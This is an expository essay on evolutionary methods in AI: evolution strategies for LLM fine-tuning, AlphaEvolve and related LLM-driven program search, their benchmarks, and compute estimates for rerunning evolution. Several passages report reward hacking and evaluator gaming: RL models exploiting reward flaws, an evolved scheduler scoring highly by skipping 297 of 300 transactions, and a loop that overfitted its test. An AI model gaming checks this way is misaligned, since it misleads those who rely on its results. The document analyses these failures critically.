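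The population size needed depends on the model and the score. When Ba and colleagues cut the population from 64 to 16, training reward fell by 3.5 points on a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 0.3 points on one with 3 billion. If the score counts only right and wrong answers, the population needs a minimum size, because two copies often get the same score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a formula for this minimum. If 90% of pairs of opposite mutations tie, the population must have at least 29 pairs for a 95% chance that the two scores differ in at least one pair.

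A more radical explanation is that good solutions are common near a pretrained model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that random changes to the parameters of large models often improve them on particular tasks, and that letting several of the improved models vote does about as well as GRPO or evolution strategies. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains, and also matched or exceeded them on most reasoning tasks without changing any parameters. They added random biases to the model's outputs, selected the versions that did best, and let them vote. The voting results therefore don't show that the mutated models had better parameters.

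### Starting from scratch

All these language-model experiments began with models that gradient descent had already trained, and pretraining may be why the landscape is so easy to search. MeZO worked only when Malladi and colleagues worded each task to resemble text prediction.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, tested evolution strategies on pretraining itself. Their method, EGGROLL, makes large populations practical by using simpler mutations. Mutating a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters normally takes 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL draws only 8,192, one for each row and one for each column, and mutates each parameter by the product of its row and column numbers. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the simplification adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance.

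With a population of 1,048,576, EGGROLL trained a small language model from scratch to an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A model of the same depth and width trained by gradient descent reached 3.58. But EGGROLL used about 180 times as much processor time, the two networks had different designs, and the gradient descent was a very basic form. EGGROLL did much worse with a population of two than with large populations. Small populations can train a small network on an easier task. Dailey and colleagues used 16 copies of a 60,000-parameter network, which learned to read handwritten digits. For pretraining language models, the evidence still strongly favours gradient descent.

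### Where selection keeps an advantage

Evolution strategies don't need the network's derivative, so they can train networks without a useful one. EGGROLL's small language model used only whole numbers, and *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies the same kind of mutation to networks whose units either fire or stay silent. A reward without a derivative is a weaker reason to choose evolution, because GRPO can also handle such rewards. Smooth scores remain useful even when a method doesn't require them. On one classification task, MeZO reached 94.3% accuracy when it minimised a smooth measure of error and 68.6% when it maximised accuracy directly.

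Evolution can also have an advantage when rewards are delayed. A gradient method that learns from individual actions has to estimate which of them led to the reward, and this estimate gets noisier as the number of actions grows. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by scoring the whole sequence of actions. Qiu and colleagues also report that their models exploited flaws in the reward less often than models trained by reinforcement learning. They attribute this to scoring a whole neighbourhood of mutated models, since a loophole that works only for one exact set of parameters adds little to the neighbourhood's score. The many loopholes that evolution has found elsewhere suggest that this protection is limited.

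Evolution's practical advantages are that it needs less memory and is easy to run in parallel. Backpropagation has to store the network's intermediate results, while testing a mutated network does not. On one 80-gigabyte processor, Malladi and colleagues could train a 30-billion-parameter model with MeZO but only a 2.7-billion-parameter model with backpropagation. Machines that share the same random seeds can also reconstruct each other's mutations, so they need to exchange only scores. Salimans and colleagues used this to cut the training time for a walking humanoid from 11 hours on one machine to 10 minutes on 80.

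Saving memory can make up for a less accurate gradient. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, an evolution strategy, with GRPO, a gradient-based method, on Countdown, using the same hardware and training time. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once and reached 35% accuracy, while GRPO could generate only 64 and reached 23%. They used a type of model that needs unusually little memory for each answer, which suits large populations. On more conventional models, the two methods performed about equally well.

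Evolution can also change a program's structure, whereas ordinary gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a structure that someone has chosen. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search that started with empty programs, randomly changed their mathematical operations, and kept the programs that learned best. The search discovered neural networks trained by gradient descent when it was given data labelled by other neural networks. In other runs, which began with an existing learning algorithm, evolution added two techniques that engineers already used. It added random noise when the program was likely to overfit, and learning steps that shrank over time when the program had to learn quickly.

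Searching for learning rules takes a lot of computation because each candidate has to train a network before it can be scored. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) used several training runs in multiple environments to score each candidate rule, which limited how many it could test. The best rules were new combinations of known mechanisms, partly because of the limits of the language model that proposed the changes.

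## Evolutionary search with language models writing the mutations

In the last of those studies, a language model wrote the mutations, which greatly changes what one mutation can do. Ordinary genetic programming alters or swaps pieces of code without regard to what they compute. A language model reads the program, its score and a description of the task, and proposes an edit much as a programmer would.

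In an example from *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the evolving program trains an image classifier, and one edit changes the training method by adding 20 characters to one line. A blind mutation that typed 20 random characters in the right places, from the 95 on a keyboard, would get them all right about once in 4 × 10³⁹ tries, which is nearly as unlikely as typing the whole of Dawkins's phrase at random. Selection could hardly build up the line letter by letter, because most of the intermediate versions would not run. The language model can write it in one step because it learned from many similar lines written by human programmers.

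### The AlphaEvolve loop

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. The system then repeats six steps:

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add equations or research papers.
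3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of the parent and the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits to a copy of the parent to make a child.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns one or more scores.
6. The database stores the child with its scores.

Step 3 supplies variation and step 4 inheritance. The inspiration programs also allow a kind of recombination, since the model can borrow an idea from one program and rewrite it to fit another. Selection acts through the database, which favours good programs as parents.

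AlphaEvolve used two language models, a fast one that made most of the proposals and a stronger one that occasionally made better ones. Testing a candidate can take 100 hours of computing, so the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop candidates that fail them.

In a single population, an early success could soon supply nearly all the parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve therefore divides its programs among "islands", which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. Novikov and colleagues give few details of AlphaEvolve's database, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the one in OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Each island has its own MAP-Elites grid, based on features such as a program's complexity, and a child competes for a cell on its parent's island.

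### FunSearch and the variants

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and typically needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve evolves files of several hundred lines with thousands of samples. It also improves with a better language model, whereas FunSearch did not.

Later systems mostly change how the loop chooses parents and prompts. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to use fewer samples by rejecting proposals that resemble earlier ones and by adjusting which language model it queries. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a system that evolves the prompts as well as the programs.

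The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, evolves the program that writes the mutations. Each candidate is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with code that lets it read files, make edits and run tests. An agent from an archive of earlier agents edits its own code, while the language model stays the same, and the system scores the new agent on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. Agents improved less when the agent that wrote the edits stayed fixed, or when the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

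### What these systems have found

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement concerned the kissing number, which is how many spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, where the previous best was 592. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner later applied the system to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

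AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, which then found the new method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) soon removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gave a version with 204 additions and other simple operations, which works in any number system where 2 has an inverse.

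A result from August 2026 lets us separate the contributions of people, gradient descent and evolution. Multiplying two large *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^ω operations, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best proven upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first reformulated the underlying optimisation problem so that they could adjust 7 million numbers instead of 25,000. Gradient descent on the new problem lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimisation program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. Evolution therefore contributed about 40% of the reduction, but only after people had reformulated the problem and written a program that already beat the record.

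This kind of search can produce useful results at low cost. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to look for the most 1s that fit in a grid of 0s and 1s without any three rows and three columns having 1s at all nine of their intersections. They searched 51 grid sizes, at a cost of about $15 to $30 each. In three cases, the best grid matched an upper limit that mathematicians had already proved, which settled the exact maximum, such as 116 for an 11 × 21 grid.

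The group also reports 41 new lower bounds, but these are harder to judge because nobody seems to have published earlier ones to compare them with. The search found the answer in only four of the seven cases where it was already known. The group helped the search by having the programs build grids instead of graphs, because language models handle grids better. It also gave partial credit to a second grid for having few forbidden patterns, and discouraged programs that relied on random search alone.

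Engineers have used AlphaEvolve to speed up existing software. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a form of encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it. The search started from code that experts had already tuned, and its prompts listed possible optimisations. In 24 hours on 100 of Google's AI chips, it cut the time for a central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. The largest saving came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats. The evaluator rejected any program that gave wrong answers, and a person still reviews the winning program before anyone uses it.

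### Whether selection beats sampling

All these results come from complete systems, so they don't show how much the evolutionary part contributed. A language model can also write good programs without building on earlier ones. Suppose that one in 500 of its programs reaches some target score. The chance that at least one of 2,000 independent attempts reaches it is 1 − (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. Keeping the best of many independent attempts is a single round of selection, like waiting for the monkey to type the whole phrase, but it can be practical with a language model because each attempt is far more likely to succeed.

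Cumulative selection should do better than independent attempts when a solution takes several unlikely steps. If it takes two steps, each with a one in 500 chance, independent attempts need about 250,000 programs on average, while a search that recognises and keeps the first step needs about 1,000. The value of selection therefore depends on how many unlikely steps a solution needs beyond those the language model can take at once.

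Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods, using the same family of language models and $20 per problem for each method. Plain sampling asks for a new program every time and keeps the best. Conditioned sampling asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three random ones that ran without errors, along with their scores, and asks for 20 more. After ten such generations it starts again. It has inheritance, but a program's score does not affect its chance of becoming a parent. The table gives five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference:

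| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
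| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. In a separate test on ten programming contest problems, where each method could write 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues had help from ShinkaEvolve's developers and tuned its settings slightly in its favour, but they could run it only once per mathematical problem, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

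Changing how the problem was formulated made more difference than changing the search method. The uncertainty inequality concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the test improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the functions' building blocks to avoid rounding problems and allowed four more of them. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. This supports the theoretical conclusion that the representation matters at least as much as the selection rule.

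Advice in the prompt also had a large effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert hints, such as where to put the larger circles. It reached its best packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one without them. The same hints made both sampling methods slightly worse, perhaps because the developers wrote them to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. Differences between two systems' results can therefore easily come from their prompts.

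### What the mutations change

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined every edit in 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 problems in mathematics and programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations. A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. The most common type adjusted numerical settings, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.6 times as high for edits that made the program more efficient and 1.55 times as high for edits that changed its overall design.

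Edits that brought in outside software seemed to help most, with an odds ratio of 3.6. This figure is the least reliable because it rests on only 104 edits and because only for this type of edit did the model's labels fail a check against human judgement.

In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. This share grew over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 runs. The growth suggests that the model increasingly returns to old ideas, although restoring a line can be sensible if deleting it was a mistake.

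The line of descent from the starting program to the best one had a median of six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems, far fewer than any line that led to EQU in Avida. Most of the other edits in a run were on branches that contributed nothing to the final program, at least through direct descent.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs, kept their design fixed, and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method that needed only 24 tests. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program at the end of the run. On one geometry problem, the full run scored 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program from the same run scored 0.886. On mathematical problems, an ordinary tuning method could therefore do much of the work of later evolution with fewer tests.

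### How the budget changes the winner

Studies in this field often run each method once. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. The systems were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search during the run. The table shows the expected score from a single run and the best score from all 40. Higher is better, and the data-transfer scores are in thousandths.

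| Task | System | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning data transfers | EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| | OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| | AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 |
| | OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 |
| | AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 |

On the data-transfer task, EvoX was the worst system with one run and the best with 40. The best way to divide a budget also differed between systems. On a third task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Comparing one run of each system can therefore give the wrong ranking, which also weakens Gideoni and colleagues' evidence about individual problems.

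AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277 by scheduling only one transaction from each of three sets of 100, so it finished very quickly. The evaluator checked for repeated transactions but not for missing ones. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions. Only EvoX's best program scheduled all 300, and it ranked last of the three.

The extreme version of this loophole appeared in two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs. At that rate, a one-run study would have a 5% chance of including it, and a three-run study about 15%. The loophole also distorts the single-run average. If both runs scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 averaged about 3,900, and AdaEvolve would rank last instead of first on that average. Engineers met the same kind of problem with blind mutation, and using a mutator that can interpret code does not remove it.

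### Where building on earlier programs helps

Some tasks do benefit from iteration. Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that always gave the language model the original program instead of its improved descendants. This version did worse than the full system at finding matrix multiplication methods and sphere arrangements. The kissing number results are consistent with this. On a $20 budget, none of the three methods got beyond 438 spheres, far below the 592 that mathematicians could already arrange. AlphaEvolve reached 593 with a larger effort, but its budget is unknown and it probably had more expert guidance, so the gap between 438 and 593 does not measure the effect of selection.

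Gideoni and colleagues found that learning from earlier programs helped more clearly in machine-learning competitions, where programs are intricate and first attempts almost always crash. They compared their methods with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions. Plain sampling, even with an added step for fixing errors, matched or beat AIDE in only two of ten competitions. Conditioned sampling, which used earlier programs but again did not select them by score, did so in six.

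They expect their conclusions to hold for larger budgets too, citing a 2026 study by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs on a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment. That is useful evidence about proofs, but searching for a better sphere arrangement, where a program can improve by small amounts, may need different things.

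*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) compared ten kinds of iterative loop with repeated sampling. In each, an agent had 15 attempts to improve a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA. Seven of the ten did no better than the best of 15 independent attempts with a similar prompt. The most elaborate loop, which made the agent write down hypotheses and predictions, did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as much text. The simplest loop, which showed the model only the problem, a baseline program and its last attempt, clearly beat independent attempts, with an average score of 0.890 against 0.846.

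This advantage did not carry over to real genomic data that was not used in the search. On that data, the best program from the simple loop scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876. The loop had apparently adapted to the scoring test more than it had improved at the task.

In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the language model that writes the mutations can run its own experiments before submitting a program for scoring. One task was to pack items into as few bins as possible, placing each item before seeing the next. On a standard set of test cases, a simple traditional rule used 5.8% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's evolved rule used 5.3% more. AgenticEvolve's programs averaged between 2.9% and 4.1% more, depending on the language model. OpenEvolve and a version of AgenticEvolve without experiments both used between 5.0% and 5.6% more.

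Those two versions of AgenticEvolve had the same islands, archive and budget of scored programs, so the improvement came from better mutations, not better selection. But the experiments made each run cost several times as much. At equal cost, the version with experiments still did better on bin packing, but not always on a second task, scheduling jobs in a factory.

One of Peng and colleagues' equation-finding problems shows how experiments can replace cumulative selection. The hidden equation contained a wave whose frequency was hard to fit. Without experiments, selection on scores could solve the problem, but slowly. One island submitted a long series of guesses, each guided by the scores of earlier ones, and found the frequency on its 107th submission. The other islands then built on its work. With experiments, the model scanned possible frequencies itself, and two of the three islands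 had the right equation in their first submission.

### How much the mutator knows

These systems still evolve by natural selection in Godfrey-Smith's sense. But selection explains less of the result when mutations are biased towards improvement, and here the bias is very strong. Inheritance and selection in AlphaEvolve take a few lines of code, much as they do in the (1+1) algorithm. The mutations come from a large neural network trained by gradient descent on a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics and software relevant to the tasks.

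AlphaEvolve's discoveries are weak evidence that simple mechanisms can produce complex designs, because a language model writes the mutations. Researchers could test whether simpler mutations suffice by replacing the language model with random edits and keeping the same evaluator, budget and starting program. Peng and colleagues' equation problems offer a rough version of this comparison. PySR, which evolves formulas by ordinary genetic programming, recovered the structure of one equation out of 12. AgenticEvolve recovered six without experiments and 11 with them. The methods ran only once per problem and used different amounts of computing, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the success on these problems came from the mutator.

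Mutation in nature can also be biased towards useful changes, because genomes can evolve to vary in useful ways, as those of the Avida hosts with parasites did. But selection produces that bias within the same process, whereas a language model's bias comes from people who had already solved many related problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the natural case because its agents improve the code that writes their mutations, but a fixed language model still supplies most of their knowledge.

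The systems are better evidence about what selection can do with an unreliable source of ideas. A language model often proposes programs that are wrong or no better than their parents, and the evaluator can discard them without anyone reading them. This works with one round of selection or many, but only as well as the evaluator does, as the scheduler that skipped 297 transactions shows. Repeated selection adds most when improvements have to build on each other and the model cannot make them all at once. A better model can make more of them at once, so it may need less cumulative selection for the same task.

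## How much computing it would take to repeat evolution, and whether its success shows the task was easy

Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone to suggest useful mutations. Several philosophers and engineers have argued from this that people should soon be able to build machines of similar intelligence. To judge the argument, we need to know how much computing it would take to repeat evolution, and whether evolution's success on Earth was typical or extremely lucky.

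### From Turing's child machine to an argument about AI

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a way to build a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that its program would need no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own speed of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it. He therefore suggested writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and educating it. Experimenters were unlikely to get this program right first time, so they would teach one version, see how well it learned, and try another. In this scheme the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection.

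Turing expected experimenters to improve a learning machine faster than evolution could, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. In systems such as AlphaEvolve, language models now propose the changes. Turing also saw that a score conveys little information. A pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given, so he wanted to teach the machine through instructions as well.

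In the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec used evolution as evidence that AI was feasible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote his argument that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and that intelligent animals show the same for intelligence. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, thought that mobile robots were the direct path to human equivalence, because nearly all the natural systems with abilities like those AI researchers want are large animals that move around.

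Moravec's early argument relied heavily on faster computers. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objected that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. But the computers of 1976 might already have been fast enough if somebody had known how to program them. The existence of animals shows that intelligence can be built, but not whether what we lack is computing power or ideas.

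The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument in two steps. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument doesn't specify whether engineers would copy evolution's method, so they distinguish two versions of it. Both versions assume that producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning it did not take extraordinary luck.

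- The **argument from problem difficulty** adds that a task a blind process could manage cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, whatever method they use.
- The **argument from evolutionary algorithms** adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution within a human timescale.

The argument from problem difficulty depends on some confidence in engineers, which has to come from elsewhere. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need evolution as evidence. In the talk slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper limit on difficulty. People can plan and use theory, which is how they built supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, but evolution had much larger populations and far more time. People may therefore beat the limit by much more on some problems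 than on others.

### Counting the neurons

The argument from evolutionary algorithms can be checked with numbers. The usual unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOPS means FLOPs per second.

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of organisms, because testing candidates is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computing, and a test of intelligence would plausibly have to simulate a brain as it develops and learns. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, together they have 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals. To simulate these 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time.

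The cost then depends on how much detail the simulation needs:

| What the simulation models | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, at the cheapest | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments per neuron, at the most expensive | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

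Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low. To get 10³¹, one would have to double-count the computation saved by modelling groups of neurons. The totals in the last column multiply the rate by the 32 million seconds in a year. They don't depend on the length of the run, since a ten-year run needs a tenth of the speed of a one-year run but lasts ten times as long.

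The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, provided 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, a century of progress would make computers about 10¹⁵ times as powerful. That would almost reach the published lower figure, although Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a century would not be enough. The corrected figure supports their conclusion better, because it means the least demanding simulation would become possible after about 120 years and the most demanding after about 190.

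Insect neurons make up most of the estimate. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million people, and they had at most one ten-millionth of the world's neurons. Insects aren't ancestors of humans, so the total describes how much neural activity there was on Earth, not how much evolution needed to produce people. The count might also start too late. The computer scientist Eric Baum thinks some developments useful for AI came before nervous systems, when genomes became organised in a way that suits evolution.

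### What a designer could save

Shulman and Bostrom regard these figures as an upper estimate, because natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that is likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as defences against parasites. A designer could select for intelligence alone, using tests that gradually become harder.

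A designer could also waste fewer trials. In nature, mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and evolution does not exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. Populations also get stuck on local fitness peaks that a person might notice and avoid. Engineers do not have to evolve the chemistry that powers cells, because computers run on mains electricity. Gradient descent further reduces the computing needed to train neural networks.

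Nobody knows how much computing all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The most demanding simulation would still need 10³⁹ FLOPS after a saving of 5 orders of magnitude, far beyond any computer, while the least demanding would need only 10⁹ after a saving of 25, less than an ordinary phone provides. An estimate this uncertain can't support or refute the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and Shulman and Bostrom fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

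Their figures also leave out the computing needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. An exact physical simulation of the ancestral environment would take far more computing than is feasible. Letting evolved programs control real robots would avoid the simulation, but robots move in real time, so important developments might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that either is necessary, since an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Nobody has yet shown how simple such an environment could be, and the artificial worlds built so far have either stopped developing or grown complex very slowly.

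### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known later estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report on when AI might have an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used six "biological anchors", each of which takes something in biology as a guide to how much computing it would take to train such an AI. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation for the evolution anchor:

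10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's estimate covers roughly the time that neurons have existed and takes a tiny worm as the typical animal. Together, the animals perform 10²⁵ FLOP every second, the same as the neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's simulation that needs the least computing. The totals differ by a factor of three only because Cotra rounds a billion years down to 10¹⁶ seconds.

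Cotra treated 10⁴¹ as a soft upper limit and gave this anchor a weight of 10% in the overall forecast. Critics have proposed changes in both directions:

| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Energy, converted at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Neural activity alone (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy, converted at the theoretical limit of efficiency | 10⁴⁵ |
| Neural activity, with an allowance for evolution having been lucky | up to 10⁴⁷ |
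| Every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ |

Jennifer Lin objected that rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs to search, and bodies to connect the brains to their surroundings. Lin thought the environment could account for a significant fraction of the total computation. Nuño Sempere's estimates for simulating an environment start at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹ FLOP. The disagreement is about what the environment must contain. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up trying to improve on Sempere's estimates after about twenty hours. They note that critics often fail to distinguish what evolution used from what people would need to produce intelligence by an evolutionary method. People would need far less than the estimate for simulating every molecule, unless intelligence somehow depends on the position of each molecule in the sea.

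The energy estimates are less certain than they look. Ahuja and Schmidt describe the energy as everything the Earth received from the Sun, but that would give a much larger figure than the 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP in the table. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or about 5 × 10³³ joules in a billion years. A human body uses about 100 watts, and Cotra's figure for its brain is 10¹⁵ FLOPS. At that efficiency, the sunlight corresponds to 5 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, over a million times the table's figure. The table's figure must therefore leave out nearly all of the energy. That may be reasonable, since most sunlight only warms rock and water, but it makes the bound only as certain as the choice of what to leave out.

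Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, would discard biological anchors and expected AI much sooner than they imply. Ahuja and Schmidt list this among objections about paradigm shifts. If developers find a new way to build AI, it may need far less computing, and nothing in biology shows when they will find it. Lin also expected a change of paradigm to matter but thought it might add more than thirty years. The objection is a good reason not to use 10⁴¹ as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to using the figure as an upper limit, which would still hold if a new method needed less computing.

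### What AI developers have needed

PaLM, a large language model that Google introduced in 2022, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is 10¹⁷ times larger. Leading models now use far more compute than PaLM did, but even 10,000 times as much as PaLM used would be 10¹³ times less than Cotra's estimate.

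Language models can write working software and help improve on published mathematics, as AlphaEvolve's results show. Until recently, only human brains had these abilities, and developers produced them with far less computing than evolution used. This is strong evidence that the evolution anchor greatly overestimates the computing AI requires.

The success of language models such as PaLM is much weaker evidence that anyone could repeat evolution with little computing. These models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already built, and they use learning algorithms that people designed. Like chemists who improve enzymes, AI developers start from something nature has already supplied. The 10²⁴ operations used to train PaLM do not include the computing that went into producing human text.

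Some people think training should be compared with one lifetime of human learning instead of with evolution, as a comment on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* proposes. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a billion seconds, or about 31 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as PaLM's training. The close match is partly luck, because estimates of the brain's speed vary by several orders of magnitude. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to designing the learning algorithm, and FLOP may be a poor measure of that work.

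### Why being here proves so little

All these estimates assume that a planet like Earth usually produces intelligence given enough time. If only one such planet in a million does, an engineer who repeats evolution might have to simulate a million Earths. Ege Erdil's correction for luck has this effect, raising the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude to the 10⁴⁷ in the table.

Evolution's success on Earth, the only planet we have been able to examine closely, does not by itself show that intelligence is easy to evolve. People could not have found themselves on a planet where it failed. Shulman and Bostrom imagine two possibilities. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ because workable designs are so rare. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its own past finds that evolution produced intelligence. This is an observation selection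 effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers came to exist can be observed. *Observer selection effects* notes that the ancestors of every intelligent species must have passed through whatever unlikely events intelligence requires, however many there are.

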